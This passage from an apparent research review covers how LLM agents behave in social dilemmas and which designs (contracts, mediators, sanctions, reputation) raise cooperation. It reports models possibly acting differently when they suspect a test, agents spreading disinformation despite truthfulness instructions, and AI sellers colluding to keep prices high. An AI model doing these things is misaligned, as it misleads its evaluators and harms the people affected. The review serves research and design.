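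Models might also behave differently because they suspect a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model check 2,666 records of reasoning for signs that the tested model had recognised a test and adjusted its behaviour. It found such signs in nine records (0.34%). This method can detect only suspicions that appear in the text, and for half of the ten models the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning. If models behave better when they suspect a test, their conduct outside tests would be worse than these studies suggest.

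Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. Backmann and colleagues found that paraphrasing two of their prompts changed two models' morality scores by only 1.8 percentage points on average, but changes in format can matter more. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that the format of the persona description had a statistically significant effect on how often GPT-5.2 and three other models cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. Designers should therefore test agents with the exact prompts they plan to use.

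### What designers can change

**Payoffs and institutions.** Tewolde and colleagues compared several additions to their four social dilemmas. The table uses the same scale from 0 to 1. The simulation of spreading models does not apply to reputation, where partners change every round.

| Addition to the game | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---:|---:|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
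| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **New partners, whose past actions are visible** | 0.32 | – |
| **New partners, with a longer chain of records** | 0.23 | – |
| **A mediator that can act for the players** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts with payments that depend on actions** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best at first, and competition between models then increased cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each type of addition can make that outcome's payoffs stable, provided play is likely enough to continue and reputation includes the longer records. However, universal defection remains an equilibrium.

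The theorem does not help with the civility game, because both walkers prefer the unethical equilibrium to being civil. It also does not help with honest reporting in MoralSim's public goods game, because honest reporting on average makes neither partner better off. In a pricing game, the same additions could help sellers keep prices high. A designer should therefore use these additions only where the players prefer the ethical outcome.

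The moral settings in MoralSim are the best evidence that stating norms in the prompt can improve agents' conduct without any change in payoffs. But stated norms are not enough by themselves. GPT-4o's score rose by 48 percentage points, while Qwen3-235B's rose by only 8, and in El and Zou's experiments disinformation rose despite an instruction to remain truthful. Training on moral rewards changes the model itself, but its effects do not carry over reliably to new games.

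Cobben and colleagues added five arrangements to their stories, including an exchange of messages, binding commitments and a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. Across six models, all five increased the share of socially best outcomes, by 3 percentage points for binding commitments and 31 for the mediator. But in Chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with commitments. Models often drove straight on when they learned that the other side would swerve. Training may help models make better use of communication. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resolve value conflicts by negotiating with a copy of itself, though nothing in their set-up rewarded wrongdoing.

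**Sanctions.** In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient. If all seven agents were in the group with sanctions and six contributed everything, the seventh would gain about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. One punishment token from each of the other six would take away 18, which is enough to deter it. But the models preferred rewards, whereas people had punished more often than they rewarded. Rewards can also make contributing worthwhile but, like the subsidy for ethical walkers, they must still be paid once everybody complies.

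Models also sometimes sanction the wrong partners. Some small models punished generous contributors, and the models in CoopEval cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. A designer who relies on agents to enforce a norm should check whom they punish and reward.

Choosing a different model can matter more than rewording the prompt. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models in a social dilemma split into egoistic and altruistic types, and this split persisted across all the prompts tested. In MoralSim, the four lowest-scoring models in the neutral setting were also the four lowest in the moral settings, in the same order.

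Tests in which a model meets only copies of itself can be too optimistic. In GT-HarmBench, pairing different models lowered the rate of socially best outcomes by 6 percentage points on average, mainly at the expense of the most cooperative models. Differences between agents can help when the aim is to prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows in a pricing model that sellers find it harder to keep prices high if they differ in patience, because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut. Similarly, one impatient player is enough to end an arrangement enforced by grim trigger, whether it protects a shared lake or a high price.
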